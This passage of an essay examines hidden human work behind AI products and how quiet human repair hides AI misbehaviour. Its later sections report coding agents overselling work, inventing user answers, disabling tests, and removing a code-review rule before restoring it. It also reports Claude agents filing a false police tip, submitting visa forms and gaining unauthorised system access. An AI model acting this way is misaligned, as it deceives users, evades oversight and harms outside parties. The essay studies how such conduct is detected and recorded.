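Requests can also come all at once. If a power cut put out the traffic lights across a city and 500 cars sent requests within the same minute, 70 assistants taking 30 seconds each would not reach the last cars for about three and a half minutes. Those cars might all pull over safely and add nothing to the crash statistics, but still block many streets. Zoox says in its letter that it tracks how busy its assistants are and will put fewer robotaxis into service if necessary, so the number of assistants available can limit the number of cars.

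If intervention rates were published, companies that wanted to look more autonomous could set their cars to ask fewer questions and guess more often. In Austin, the car reasonably stopped and sent a question, but a ranking by number of requests would have counted that against Waymo even if the assistant had answered correctly. Reporting crashes and stoppages alongside how often an answer changed the car's plan would reduce the temptation to make cars guess, because cars that guessed more might also crash or stop more often.

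## What do hidden operators and annotators do behind products sold as AI?

Driverless car companies admit that their remote assistants exist, but other companies have sold services as automatic without telling customers, or even investors, that people were doing much of the work. The anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri call this hidden labor "ghost work".

Gray and Suri (2019) studied this hidden work for five years in the United States and India. Their team did more than 200 interviews, collected tens of thousands of survey responses and ran dozens of experiments. They looked at four platforms that supply online workers: Amazon's Mechanical Turk, Microsoft's internal platform UHRS, the start-up LeadGenius, and Amara, a nonprofit that captions and translates videos.

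These platforms let a company's software hire a person much as it would call another program. The software sends a picture and a question, and an answer comes back. The customer sees no sign of a person, and often the programmer doesn't either. Suri had run experiments on these platforms for years without learning much about the people who did the tasks. When Gray asked others who hired these workers what they knew about them, some wondered why they would want to know.

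In one of the book's examples, an Uber driver shaves off his beard, so his selfie no longer matches the photo on file and Uber's software suspends his account. A woman in Hyderabad compares the two photos against a timer and approves him, just in time for him to pick up a passenger in Chicago. Gray and Suri imagined this scene from what they knew of such workers, and did not watch anyone do this job. They estimated that one in 100 American Uber pickups, or about 13,000 a day, depended on such a check. The passenger and the driver might well assume that the software can recognise a man without his beard, but in this case it could not.

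*The trainer, the verifier, the imitator* (Tubaro, Casilli and Coville, 2020) divides the hidden work behind AI into three roles. Trainers prepare the data an AI learns from, imitators do tasks in the AI's place, and verifiers check its output. The researchers studied this work in France in 2017 and 2018 by surveying 908 workers on the platform Foule Factory and interviewing workers, clients and platform owners. The roles overlap, but the division is useful for judging performance figures because imitators and verifiers improve the results customers get without changing the AI, while trainers can improve the AI itself.

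### Imitating an AI

Having people imitate an AI can be an honest way to start a product. The founders of Julie Desk, a French company that sells an assistant for arranging meetings by email, spent eight months answering every request by hand. They used what they learned about scheduling patterns to write the software.

Other start-ups never built the software. One Parisian founder told Tubaro and colleagues that "Madagascar is the leader in French artificial intelligence", because competitors sent all their work to people there. The founder had an obvious interest in saying so, but a student who had interned at a different company described the same practice. That company sold luxury travel recommendations supposedly based on automatic analysis of customers' social media. Workers in Madagascar did everything, and the company used no machine learning.

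Tubaro and colleagues think cost explains much of this. Sorting an image into a category costs one or two cents, but labelling every pixel, as the most precise training data requires, costs a few dollars. A start-up under pressure to show results may find it cheaper to pay people to do the AI's task.

It is hard to say how common this is. In 2019, the investment firm MMC Ventures reviewed more than 2,800 European companies that called themselves AI start-ups and found evidence of AI in about 60% of them. The other 40%, which newspapers reported did not use AI, may have used ordinary software instead of hidden workers, and some of the 60% may have used hidden workers alongside their AI.

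The best-documented allegations concern nate, an app that promised to complete a purchase at any online shop with a single tap. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Complaint* (2025) accuses nate's founder, Albert Saniger, of raising more than $42 million by misleading investors about the app's AI.

In February 2020, an investor's employee asked Saniger about the app's "failure rate today in terms of when a human needs to get involved". Saniger replied that the automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and more than 99% of the time on the sites that mattered most to nate's target customers. The SEC alleges that people were completing virtually all the orders by hand. In June 2021, as nate was finishing its next fundraising round, an employee told Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

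The investor asked about nate's standalone performance. If 95% of orders had gone through with contractors typing them in, that figure would have been accurate only as a measure of assisted performance. The complaint doesn't give the share of orders that went through.

The same investor tried the app before investing. An employee successfully bought something through it, but the purchase would have looked the same whether software or a contractor had filled in the order form. According to the complaint, Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them potential investors' email addresses so that staff could complete those investors' orders promptly. A slow order was one of the few things that might have exposed the contractors. Saniger had allegedly told another investor that an average order took 10 seconds, and a person would have needed much longer.

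nate did measure its own automation. In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, which is prosecuting Saniger, says the company had an "automation rate dashboard". Saniger allegedly restricted access to it and sometimes told people that the data were a trade secret. Waymo gave the same reason for withholding its remote assistance figures. It can be a genuine reason, but outsiders can't tell from a refusal alone whether it is.

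In the autumn of 2021, nate began completing a significant share of orders with bots, simpler programs that work only on websites they have been set up for. Any automation rate from that period would have been above zero, but it would not have supported Saniger's claim to investors that nate's AI could find its way around shopping sites as a person does.

Nobody has proved these allegations in court. MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges over AI claims* (December 2025) reported that Saniger had been released on a $250,000 bond and could live in Spain. No verdict seems to have followed.

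A better-known story about people posing as an AI is probably false, at least in its popular form. Builder.ai, a London company that made apps for businesses and promoted an AI assistant called Natasha, became insolvent in May 2025. A claim then spread online that 700 engineers in India had been pretending to be Natasha. Former engineers denied this to the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer. They said the company employed many developers to build customers' apps, while a separate team built Natasha using language models.

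The company may still have exaggerated what its AI did. In 2019, when it was called Engineer.ai, The Wall Street Journal reported that it relied on human engineers for most of the work it attributed to AI. Both accounts can be true, because a company can overstate how much its AI does without having anyone impersonate the AI. It is unclear how much of each app software built, and customers could not work that out from the finished app.

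Sometimes people imitate an AI for only some of its tasks. Google's Duplex phoned restaurants to make reservations, and Tubaro and colleagues cite a report that people made up to 25% of the calls as of May 2019. If people made a quarter of the calls and every call ended in a booking, the software made only 75 of every 100 bookings. Nobody could say how it would have done on the other 25 calls, and the same is true of the tasks that office staff keep away from their AI.

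### Verifying its output

After Julie Desk wrote its software, operators still approved every email before it went out. The founders said the machine got 80% right and people corrected the other 20%. Clients would have seen few of these errors, but they could have learned about them from the two figures, which the company published.

Presto Automation sold Presto Voice, a system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. The company said that versions using its own technology eliminated human order taking. In January 2025, the SEC (2025) announced settled charges against Presto for misleading statements about the product. According to the SEC's order, staff abroad, mainly in the Philippines and India, processed the vast majority of orders placed through Presto Voice.

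According to the SEC order quoted in Cooley PubCo's *SEC charges AI washing* (2025), the first version of Presto's own technology needed a person to step in on every customer order. A more advanced pilot version needed a person to enter the order about 70% of the time from June until at least December 2023. Staff who entered orders themselves were imitating the AI as much as checking its output. The drop from 100% to 70% suggests that the AI was improving, although the SEC order gives no information on how hard the other 30% of customer orders were.

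The published figure concealed this work because it measured the share of orders completed "without restaurant staff intervention". Someone in Manila who enters an order is not on the restaurant's staff, so the order would still count towards that share. Ropes & Gray's *AI Washing Enforcement in the Final Days of the Gensler Administration* (2025) explains that, in the SEC's view, the metric gave the false impression that the technology needed little or no human input.

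Suppose workers abroad entered 70 of 100 orders and the restaurant's own staff had to step in on five. Presto could report 95% by this measure, although the AI had completed at most 30 orders without help. A restaurant owner might reasonably care most about the 95%, because it shows how much time its employees save. But an investor needs to know about the 70 orders entered abroad, because Presto has to pay people to enter them and would have to pay more people if it opened in more restaurants.

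The hidden work in Amazon's Just Walk Out shops is harder to assess. Cameras and sensors there record what customers take, and Amazon charges them after they leave. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* mentions media reports about hundreds of workers in India who remotely kept checkout running smoothly. The most widely repeated numbers come from The Information, a technology news site. Citing someone who had worked on the technology, it reported in April 2024 that people had reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022, when Amazon's target was 50.

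Amazon called this account inaccurate. It said the workers mainly annotated video to improve the system, and checked only a small minority of purchases, when the system could not determine with confidence what a customer had taken. Amazon does not seem to have published its own review rate.

Even a reliable review rate would not tell us how accurate the AI was. Suppose people reviewed 700 of 1,000 sales and caught every error, and the unreviewed sales had no errors. If they corrected 20 sales, the AI would have got about 98% of the 1,000 right by itself. If they corrected 300, it would have got 70% right. After the corrections, customers' receipts would be equally accurate in both cases. To work out the AI's accuracy, we would need to know how often a person changed the result, and that figure is missing here, as it is for Waymo's remote assistance.

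The Information's source and Amazon may also have been counting different things. Someone who labels the video of a sale a week later might call that a review, but the customer has already paid by then, so the worker would only be training the system for future sales.

### Training it

J., one of the people Tubaro and colleagues interviewed, spent six months working on the French version of a virtual assistant sold by a large technology company. She listened to recordings of users, mostly 3 to 15 seconds long, and compared them with the assistant's transcriptions. She corrected any mistakes and noted background sounds that might have caused them. Her corrections came too late to help those users, who already had their answers, but were meant to stop the assistant from repeating its mistakes.

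J.'s work therefore helped build the AI, whereas an operator at Julie Desk who fixed an email was only repairing it. If both stopped working, the assistant would keep what it had learned from J.'s corrections, but Julie Desk's clients would immediately start receiving the errors.

Suppose the vendor of the letter-writing software trains a new version on the office's corrections, and it gets 88 of 100 drafts right instead of 80. If the staff still fix three-quarters of the errors, the office sends out 97 good letters instead of 95. The office gains only two points, while the AI gains eight. People's work produced those eight points, but the AI would keep them if all the staff left, just as a student keeps the French they learned from a teacher.

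A company has to test the new version on fresh requests to know whether it has improved, because a system that has memorised the corrected examples will do well on those and may do no better on others. Doing a task by hand for a long time also doesn't automatically produce an AI that can do it. By June 2021, nate's contractors had allegedly been placing orders for more than a year, and the automation rate was still essentially zero.

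### How annotators decide what is right

An AI trained on people's judgements is limited by the quality of those judgements, which annotators often have to make with little guidance. Gray and Suri describe Justin, a stay-at-home father who labelled pictures of furniture. The instructions for such tasks were no more than two sentences long, and he had to claim a task within seconds or lose it to someone else. He had never heard of a camelback couch, a sofa with a curved back, so he spent "an enormous amount of time on Google" before he could answer.

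Kala, a 43-year-old in Bangalore with a degree in electrical engineering, had to judge whether English phrases contained adult content. When she was unsure of a word, she asked her teenage sons. Together they decided that a sentence containing "chick flick" was harmless, and she clicked "no". The system recorded only the click, so nobody who used her label later could tell that it had been a difficult case or that two teenagers had helped settle it.

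Annotators also have to guess what their work is for. Some of the French workers had to outline the vegetables in photographs of salads. One, a teacher, worked out that the pictures were for a nutrition app. Another could not see why anyone would need a circle around a tomato. An app that estimates calories needs a slice of tomato half hidden under the lettuce to be labeled, but a program that counts whole tomatoes may not, so two careful workers with different ideas about the purpose could label the same photograph differently.

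More recent accounts suggest that poor guidance remains common. The campaign group TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company Alphabet and its contractors, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. In the survey, 87% said they were regularly given tasks they had not been adequately trained for. Among those given estimated completion times, more than half felt that these were often too short to do the task accurately. The survey is small, and both organisations campaign for better conditions, so its percentages may not apply to data workers in general. It also doesn't measure how many labels were wrong.

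Low pay gives annotators a reason to hurry. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) quotes Oskarina Fuentes, who works for five labelling platforms from her home in Medellín, Colombia, and earns between 5 and 25 US cents per task. To make $5 an hour at those rates, a worker could spend three minutes on each 25-cent task or 36 seconds on each 5-cent task, and looking up an unfamiliar sofa could easily take longer than that.

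Some annotators have better conditions. As chatbots have become more capable, companies have needed specialists to judge their answers. Dawn reports that a subsidiary of the labelling company Scale AI lists work for biologists, programmers and speakers of Malay at $30 to $50 an hour. A biologist is less likely than Justin to need to look up what a question means, though experts also disagree with one another.

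### Settling disputed labels

Platforms often give the same task to several workers and use the most common answer. This works well when their mistakes are unrelated. If each worker is right 80% of the time, the majority of five will be right about 94% of the time. But unclear instructions can lead many workers to make the same mistake. If each worker has a 40% chance of reading an instruction as the client intended, the majority of five will be right about 32% of the time, which is worse than asking one person.

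Payment rules can make workers agree more often without making them more accurate. In Gray and Suri's Uber example, someone else reviews the worker's answer, and she isn't paid if it fails. She has no real opportunity to complain. If she thinks the reviewer will see the photographs differently, she has a good reason to give the answer the reviewer is likely to want.

In companies that employ annotators directly, disputes often go to a manager. Milagros Miceli, Martin Schuessler and Tianling Yang did fieldwork at annotation companies in Argentina and Bulgaria for a study published in 2020. They found that annotators had little say over how to interpret the data, because clients and managers imposed their categories. This is reasonable when the client is deciding what its own product should do, such as whether a supermarket's app should list tomatoes under fruit. But the finished dataset may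 not show that a label was a business decision, and a researcher who uses it later might mistake the label for a fact.

### Annotators' judgements as the answer key

Developers commonly set aside some labelled examples to test the system, so annotators' judgements determine both what it learns and how it is scored. A system that has learned the annotators' habits can score well even where those habits are wrong.

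This work has become more complicated with chatbots, because many requests have no single right answer. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes leaked documents about hundreds of contractors whom OpenAI pays to read real ChatGPT prompts. For each prompt, a contractor summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and criticises several possible replies. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

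To write the summary, the contractor has to interpret the user's words, much as ELIZA's users interpreted its replies, and can't ask the user what they meant. Sometimes the screen includes a summary of the user's earlier conversations, which probably helps but can also mislead. If a user often asks for help with a novel, the contractor might assume that a question about a real illness is for the book.

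Suppose contractors misread 15 of every 100 prompts. A chatbot that always gave users what they wanted would get poor ratings on those 15 and score 85%. A chatbot that learned to read prompts as the contractors do could score 100% while giving 15 users answers they didn't want. Training on the ratings would still be worthwhile if most of them were sound, because the chatbot would learn from the other 85. But small gains near the top of its score would be a poor guide to whether users were getting better answers.

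The AI can also help produce the labels it is judged against. Tubaro and colleagues describe a system from the labelling company Figure Eight in which the computer labels the examples it is most confident about and people label the rest. This saves a lot of time, but if nobody checks the computer's confident mistakes, they are recorded as correct answers, as are errors that reviewers miss. Developers can avoid the problem by having people label a separate test set without seeing the computer's suggestions.

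### Staged robot demonstrations

Robot demonstrations can conceal people's work by not showing it. *Behind the Curtain*, an essay published by the Social Science Research Council's Just Tech programme, draws on a year of research inside a robotics laboratory. After months of failure, the team's humanoid robot reached for a bottle and removed the cap, and this success became one second of a demonstration video.

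A clip of one success can't show how often a robot succeeds. A robot that manages a task once in every 100 attempts has an 87% chance of managing it at least once in 200, so a patient team can probably film a success with a very unreliable robot. In the months before this success, the engineers had also guided the robot's movements by hand and arranged the room to suit its limits. The essay doesn't make clear how much of this help the robot still needed on the night it worked.

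At a conference, a humanoid robot hugged a speaker who had asked it for a hug. Out of the audience's sight, an operator wearing a virtual reality headset controlled the robot's every movement. This is an example of what Tubaro and colleagues call imitation, and the operator had needed intensive training to do it. The hug showed that the robot's body could make the movements safely, but it provided no evidence that the robot's software could have produced them.

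At a robot racing competition, four engineers accompanied one team's humanoid around an obstacle course. Two handled a frame that would hold the robot if it fell, and the other two steered it with a keyboard and a remote control. The camera operator stayed close to the team but kept only the robot in the shot. The audience in the hall could presumably see the engineers, but someone who watched only the video might think the robot was autonomous.

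The engineers may not have meant to deceive anyone. Failure was so routine in the laboratory that they no longer thought it worth mentioning to outsiders. They also treated it as ordinary that a broken robot could take up to two weeks to mend. This is mechanical maintenance, which aeroplanes and lifts also need, rather than repair of AI output, but a company planning to buy such a robot would have to pay for it.

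Just Tech concludes that the autonomy in headlines is a performance, not a real feature of the machines. One laboratory and a few public events are too little evidence for such a broad claim. The essay also cites Waymo's remote assistants in the Philippines, but Waymo has far too few assistants to be driving its cars. The essay's evidence is much stronger on demonstrations, where the audience often can't tell whether anyone is steering or how many attempts came before the one in the video.

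## How does repair hide misbehaviour?

The robotics engineers saw so many failures that they stopped mentioning them to outsiders. People who fix an AI's mistakes can leave their own managers just as poorly informed. This matters most for misbehaviour, where an AI acts against its instructions or gives a false account of its work. If an AI deletes a file it was told to leave alone and someone restores it from a backup, no harm is done, but the AI is still just as likely to delete other protected files.

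### Why capable nurses left problems in place

In *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) show how quick fixes can keep an organisation from learning. They analysed 239 hours of observation of 26 nurses at nine hospitals, eight of which they chose for their reputation for excellent nursing, and then interviewed 12 nurses.

They recorded 194 failures, about one every 74 minutes. Of these, 166 were "problems", where something the nurse needed was missing or something was in the way. The other 28 were "errors", where somebody did a task wrongly or unnecessarily. For example, staff prepared a patient for a colonoscopy before a specialist had decided whether she should have one, and it turned out she should not.

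In 93% of the problems, the nurses did only what was needed to carry on caring for the patient. One night nurse ran out of clean linen and took some from another unit. Her patients got clean beds, but her unit was just as likely to run out again. Nurses also did something about the cause in only the remaining 7%, and the researchers counted this generously, since telling a manager or the department responsible was enough.

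These nurses had little time to investigate failures. Coping with them took about 33 minutes of an eight-hour shift, and nine out of ten nurses observed for a whole shift stayed late without pay, by 45 minutes on average. Most of the nurses who were asked also found it gratifying to get round an obstacle by themselves. Harvard University (2002) reported that the most experienced nurses were especially good at quick fixes, and quoted Tucker saying that hospitals had "no organizational mechanism to learn from these individual failures". A ward with excellent nurses could therefore have very little evidence that its supplies were unreliable.

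The sample was small and deliberately unrepresentative, and a third of the observation took place at one hospital. But the pattern was similar at all nine, and hospitals with worse nursing seem unlikely to have done much better.

The same thing could easily happen with AI. Suppose the office's letter-writing software occasionally promises a customer a refund that the company doesn't offer. An employee deletes the sentence and sends the letter. The fix takes five seconds, so she doesn't mention it. Her manager sees a good letter, the vendor never hears about the fault, and the next version of the software still has it. If 20 employees each delete one such sentence a month, the software makes 240 false promises a year, but each employee sees only one a month. When a new colleague sends one of these letters without reading it, the company will probably think this is the software's first false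 promise.

The office may learn even less than the hospitals did, because a false promise in a well-written letter is much easier to overlook than a lack of linen.

### A rare danger that people usually catch

With rare but serious misbehaviour, quiet repair can make a system look safe until the company uses it more widely. Suppose an AI agent takes a dangerous action once in every 1,000 runs, where a run is one task from start to finish, and people catch 98% of these actions in time. The company then has one incident per 50,000 runs. Pleased with this record, it increases the number of runs tenfold, and people now catch only half of the dangerous actions:

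| | Runs per month | Dangerous actions | Caught | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50,000 | 50 | 49 | 1 |
| After | 500,000 | 500 | 250 | 250 |

Incidents rise 250-fold although the AI has not changed, because there are ten times as many dangerous actions and the share that people miss rises 25-fold, from 2% to 50%.

A fall to 50% may be optimistic. If the same reviewers checked 50,000 runs as carefully as before and let the other 450,000 through unchecked, they would catch 49 dangerous actions and miss 451.

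The company could not have predicted this from its incident record, because an unchecked agent that took a dangerous action once in 50,000 runs would have had the same record. With that agent, ten times as many runs would have led to ten incidents a month instead of 250. To tell the two agents apart, the company would have needed to know how many dangerous actions its staff were catching.

A short trial would not have helped much either. With an average of one incident a month, a two-week trial has about a 60% chance of ending without one. Once the system is running, a small drop in reviewers' vigilance is hard to notice, but if they catch 96% of dangerous actions instead of 98%, incidents double.

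### Coding agents that overstate their success

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), by the research organisation Transluce, estimates how often coding agents misbehave in real use. The researchers examined about 8,600 sessions, some from the SWE-chat logs and the rest from Transluce's own use of coding agents, for "overselling" and "monitor evasion". An agent was overselling if its messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work was better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the evidence in the session supported. Monitor evasion meant weakening a check on its own work without the user's permission, for example by switching off a test.

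They found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions, or about 86, and severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of 4,990.

Claude Opus 5 judged the sessions using detailed written instructions. For overselling, it had to list the agent's claims about its work, look in the session for evidence of each one, and disregard any claim that came with a specific enough caveat. A case was severe if it was flagrant, such as an invented test result, or if it had serious consequences, such as untested code going live. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then argued as strongly as it could that the behaviour was absent, and decided whether to overturn the verdict. The researchers refined the instructions by reading flagged cases and comparing the results with a small set they had labelled by hand.

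Under these instructions, a case still counted if the agent later corrected itself or apologised. The 1.8% therefore measures what the agents did, whether or not anyone fixed it afterwards.

In one severe case, an agent was supposed to ask the user planning questions and record the answers for other agents to follow. The tool for asking questions was broken, and all sixteen questions came back unanswered. The agent made up answers and saved them as the user's decisions. The user then wrote, "i am really confused why i was not asked any questions", and the false record was removed from the project. Someone who looked only at the project's current files would see nothing wrong.

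Most repairs of this kind leave no incident record. Suppose an agent reports that all the tests pass when it hasn't run them. The programmer runs them, sees three fail, tells the agent to fix the code and saves the working version. A bug tracker lists faults in the program, and these have now been fixed. The false report remains only in the session log, which nobody has a particular reason to reread.

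If agents oversold severely in 1.8% of sessions everywhere, a team of 50 programmers who each ran 20 sessions a week would have 18 severe cases a week. Each programmer would see about one every three weeks, which is rare enough to dismiss.

But the rate probably varies. It was only 0.1% in Transluce's own sessions. Almost half of the severe cases of monitor evasion in the study came from a single user, possibly because that user had detailed review rules, so agents had more rules to break. The true SWE-chat rate could also be higher than 1.8%, because the judge had to treat unclear cases as not severe, and because the dataset leaves out sessions in which the user threw away all of the agent's work, as a programmer might well do after catching an agent lying about its tests.

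Agents, as well as people, can undo changes that would have revealed misbehaviour. In another session, an agent removed the rule that someone had to review its code, added the code to the project's main version, and immediately put the rule back. Anyone who checked the settings the next day would have found the rule in place.

### A false tip in the spam folder

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude took actions on real websites that it should not have. It sorts them into four types: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, getting round a restriction to reach data behind an access token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on its web access. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says these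 cases had minimal real-world impact.

In one of them, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, the model landed on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the form for tips. Although it had no information about the murder, it wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

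Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the email notifying the police of the tip went to spam, and that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, just over ten weeks later. Anthropic told the police on 7 October. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had not known about the tip until then, and that they found it in the website's records, marked as spam.

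No detective saw the tip, apparently because a spam filter stopped it. The case therefore provides no evidence about how well police officers recognise false tips from an AI. It also gives little reason to expect the next false tip to be harmless, since one with slightly different wording might get past the filter and lead a detective to question somebody.

We can't draw a lesson from a harmless outcome until we know who or what dealt with the error. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that Claude agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department in May and August. If software rejected the forms automatically, they caused almost no extra work. If a clerk had to separate them from real applications, that person did unpaid repair work for Anthropic's test, and 20,000 such forms would have been a serious nuisance.

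Even an attentive detective would probably not have reported the false tip as an AI incident. Police get false tips from people too, and nothing in the one sentence made public shows that a machine wrote it. Only Anthropic's logs connected the tip to Claude. If a customer's agent had sent it, the log might have been on the customer's computer, and there might have been no investigation to find it.

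### Blame and under-reporting

Some people keep quiet about an AI's errors because they expect to get the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studied the Sepsis Watch rollout, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this kind of blame. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for a whole system's failure, even if they had little control over it, which protects the technology's reputation. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators got much of the blame even though an indicator light had led them to believe that a stuck-open valve was closed.

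The assistant who gave a Waymo car the wrong answer about a school bus could end up in a similar position, although Waymo's cars had illegally passed school buses before. So could a reviewer in the invented company, if it records only incidents. A reviewer who catches 49 dangerous actions in a month and misses one would have only the miss on file.

The nearest human sometimes deserves blame, for example for approving work without reading it. The prospect of blame gives reviewers a reason to be careful, but also a reason to keep quiet. In Tucker and Edmondson's interviews, 70% of the nurses believed their manager expected them to deal with daily disruptions on their own, and speaking up could look like incompetence. One nurse who did report a colleague from another unit, for leaving an intensive care bed on the wrong ward, began by saying, "I don't want to get anyone in trouble."

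Reporting an AI's error can be more awkward than reporting missing linen. An employee who says that a chatbot put a false figure into a contract may have to admit that they nearly signed it, or that they weren't supposed to use a chatbot for contracts. AI users and nurses have similar incentives, so they may hold back for the same reasons, but this is a guess.

Fear is only one obstacle to reporting. An AI incident gets into a public database only if somebody notices it, realises an AI was responsible, decides to report it and finds somewhere to send the report. If half of the remaining incidents were lost at each of these four steps, the database would contain one incident in 16. The real share is unknown and probably varies widely, because a car crash is much harder to overlook than a false sentence in a letter.

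Cross says that a White House task force responded to the visa forms by demanding that AI companies immediately disclose unauthorised behaviour by their agents. But a company can disclose only what it knows about, and it may never hear about the errors its customers fix.

Tucker and Edmondson recommend that managers spend time on the ward, admit their own mistakes and act on what staff tell them. The last may be the hardest. One nurse recalled that nurses on the same floor used to suggest improvements, but "no one seems to listen and now no one bothers trying". If an office added a button for reporting AI errors and then ignored the reports, staff would probably stop using it too.

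### What a log of corrections can show

Repair hides misbehaviour only if nobody records the corrections. The people who correct an AI often read its output more closely than anyone else, so a log of their corrections can be some of the best evidence of what the AI does wrong.

The invented company shows how much a log of caught actions can add. Before the expansion, it had one incident a month, and its staff caught another 49 dangerous actions. Suppose a new version of the agent takes dangerous actions twice as often. The company will average two incidents a month, but nobody would be alarmed, because the old version would have caused two or more in about a quarter of months by chance. The number of caught actions in the log, though, would rise from about 49 a month to about 98, and the company would know within weeks that something had changed.

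In *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021) trained a model to detect whether people in photographs were wearing glasses. It was right more than 99% of the time. Paid online workers then wrote short explanations of why it might have got particular photographs wrong, and a program called Deblinder grouped similar explanations. Ten AI practitioners who tried the program found consistent patterns of error, and the model improved when the researchers gave it more training examples matching those patterns.

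Cabrera and colleagues point out that one report is often enough to find a bug in ordinary software, but developers need many similar reports to tell a systematic AI failure from a random one. One employee's complaint about an invented refund might therefore achieve little, while 20 could lead the vendor to the cause. The study doesn't show that busy employees would write such reports without pay. Collecting user reports also works only where users can understand the AI's input and see its output, so it would suit AI that drafts letters better than AI that calculates credit scores.

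Researchers also have to interpret users' corrections. The Transluce researchers sometimes had only the user's reaction as evidence, and some users withdrew their complaints. Others seemed happy for an agent to skip the required checks, perhaps because it saved them time.

Somebody also has to search the right logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, staff gathering transcripts to share with METR found a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. It published this result on 9 September, and the false police tip, which was much less serious, turned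 up 19 days later.

A log of corrections also omits whatever people didn't notice. Suppose the invented company's developers use the log to eliminate 40 of the 49 dangerous actions that reviewers catch each month. That leaves nine that reviewers catch and one that they miss. The agent now takes a fifth as many dangerous actions as before, but the company still has one incident a month, because the log doesn't include the kind of action that reviewers overlook.

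## When do people miss errors or make results worse?

People may miss most of an AI's errors, and they may also overrule the AI when it is right. This is the strongest objection to the idea that results in everyday use make AI look more capable than it is. If people spoil more outputs than they repair, the AI would do better without them, and anyone who judges it by the results they produce together will underrate it.

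### Screeners who overrode faulty scores

People can repair an AI's errors without knowing that anything is broken. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave the screeners on its child welfare hotline a tool that scores families' risk from 1 to 20. A software fault turned some of the tool's inputs into zeros, so the screeners sometimes saw scores that were too low or too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault as a natural experiment. They recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with what the screeners saw and did up to December 2017.

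Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners sent almost 60% for investigation when the correct score was higher than the displayed one, and around 30% otherwise. They seem to have chosen well, because social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose displayed scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

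The screeners were worse at correcting scores that were too high. If the score for a child's risk of removal from home reached 18, they needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. They still declined to investigate 43% of the families that the tool had flagged in error, but that was only nine percentage points above the 34% they declined among all flagged families. Lower on the scale, they showed little sign of correcting scores that were too high.

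De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners did well partly because they heard the call and could look up the family's records, which were correct even when the tool's inputs were not. The screeners had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The study can't test these explanations, and the recalculated score is only an estimate of risk.

The screeners apparently never discovered the fault, although they might have if the tool had displayed its inputs. The county would not have noticed it from its results either, because the share of investigations that led to a new case rose from 18% before the tool to 21% after it, even though some of the tool's scores were wrong.

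### Errors that doctors let through

In a simulation that Joshua Biro and colleagues published in 2025, 20 primary-care doctors replied to patients' messages with the help of AI drafts. The researchers had planted errors in four of the 18 drafts. On average, the doctors missed about two-thirds of these errors, and they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Only one doctor dealt with the errors in all four drafts.

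This study was small, and the doctors may have read less carefully than usual because no real patient could be harmed. But more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, and doctors might well become less alert to errors if they were much rarer.

In practice, doctors often don't use such drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 health professionals at a large New York health system and found that they used the drafts only 19.4% of the time. If they mostly skipped the faulty ones, fewer errors would reach patients than the simulation suggests, and the drafts they sent would make the AI look more accurate than it is.

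Automation bias means following a system's recommendation despite having information that should show it is wrong, or failing to act because the system raised no alarm. It can leave people worse off than if they had no AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation in which 223 health professionals were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with none.

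How often experts make results worse after seeing AI advice varies a lot between studies. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists and other medical experts made 560 assessments of tissue samples with AI advice. They switched to the AI's view 67 times, correcting a wrong judgement 29 times and abandoning a right one 38 times. But in a trial of an AI for examining lung tissue, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found that accuracy fell after AI assistance in only 0.6% of observations and improved more often than that. These rates depend on how often each AI was wrong, so they don't show which group of experts was better at rejecting bad advice.

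Human review can also catch most errors. *For the record*, a review of software that writes medical notes from speech, cites research in which the share of notes with clinically significant errors fell from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked them.

### When the AI would do better alone

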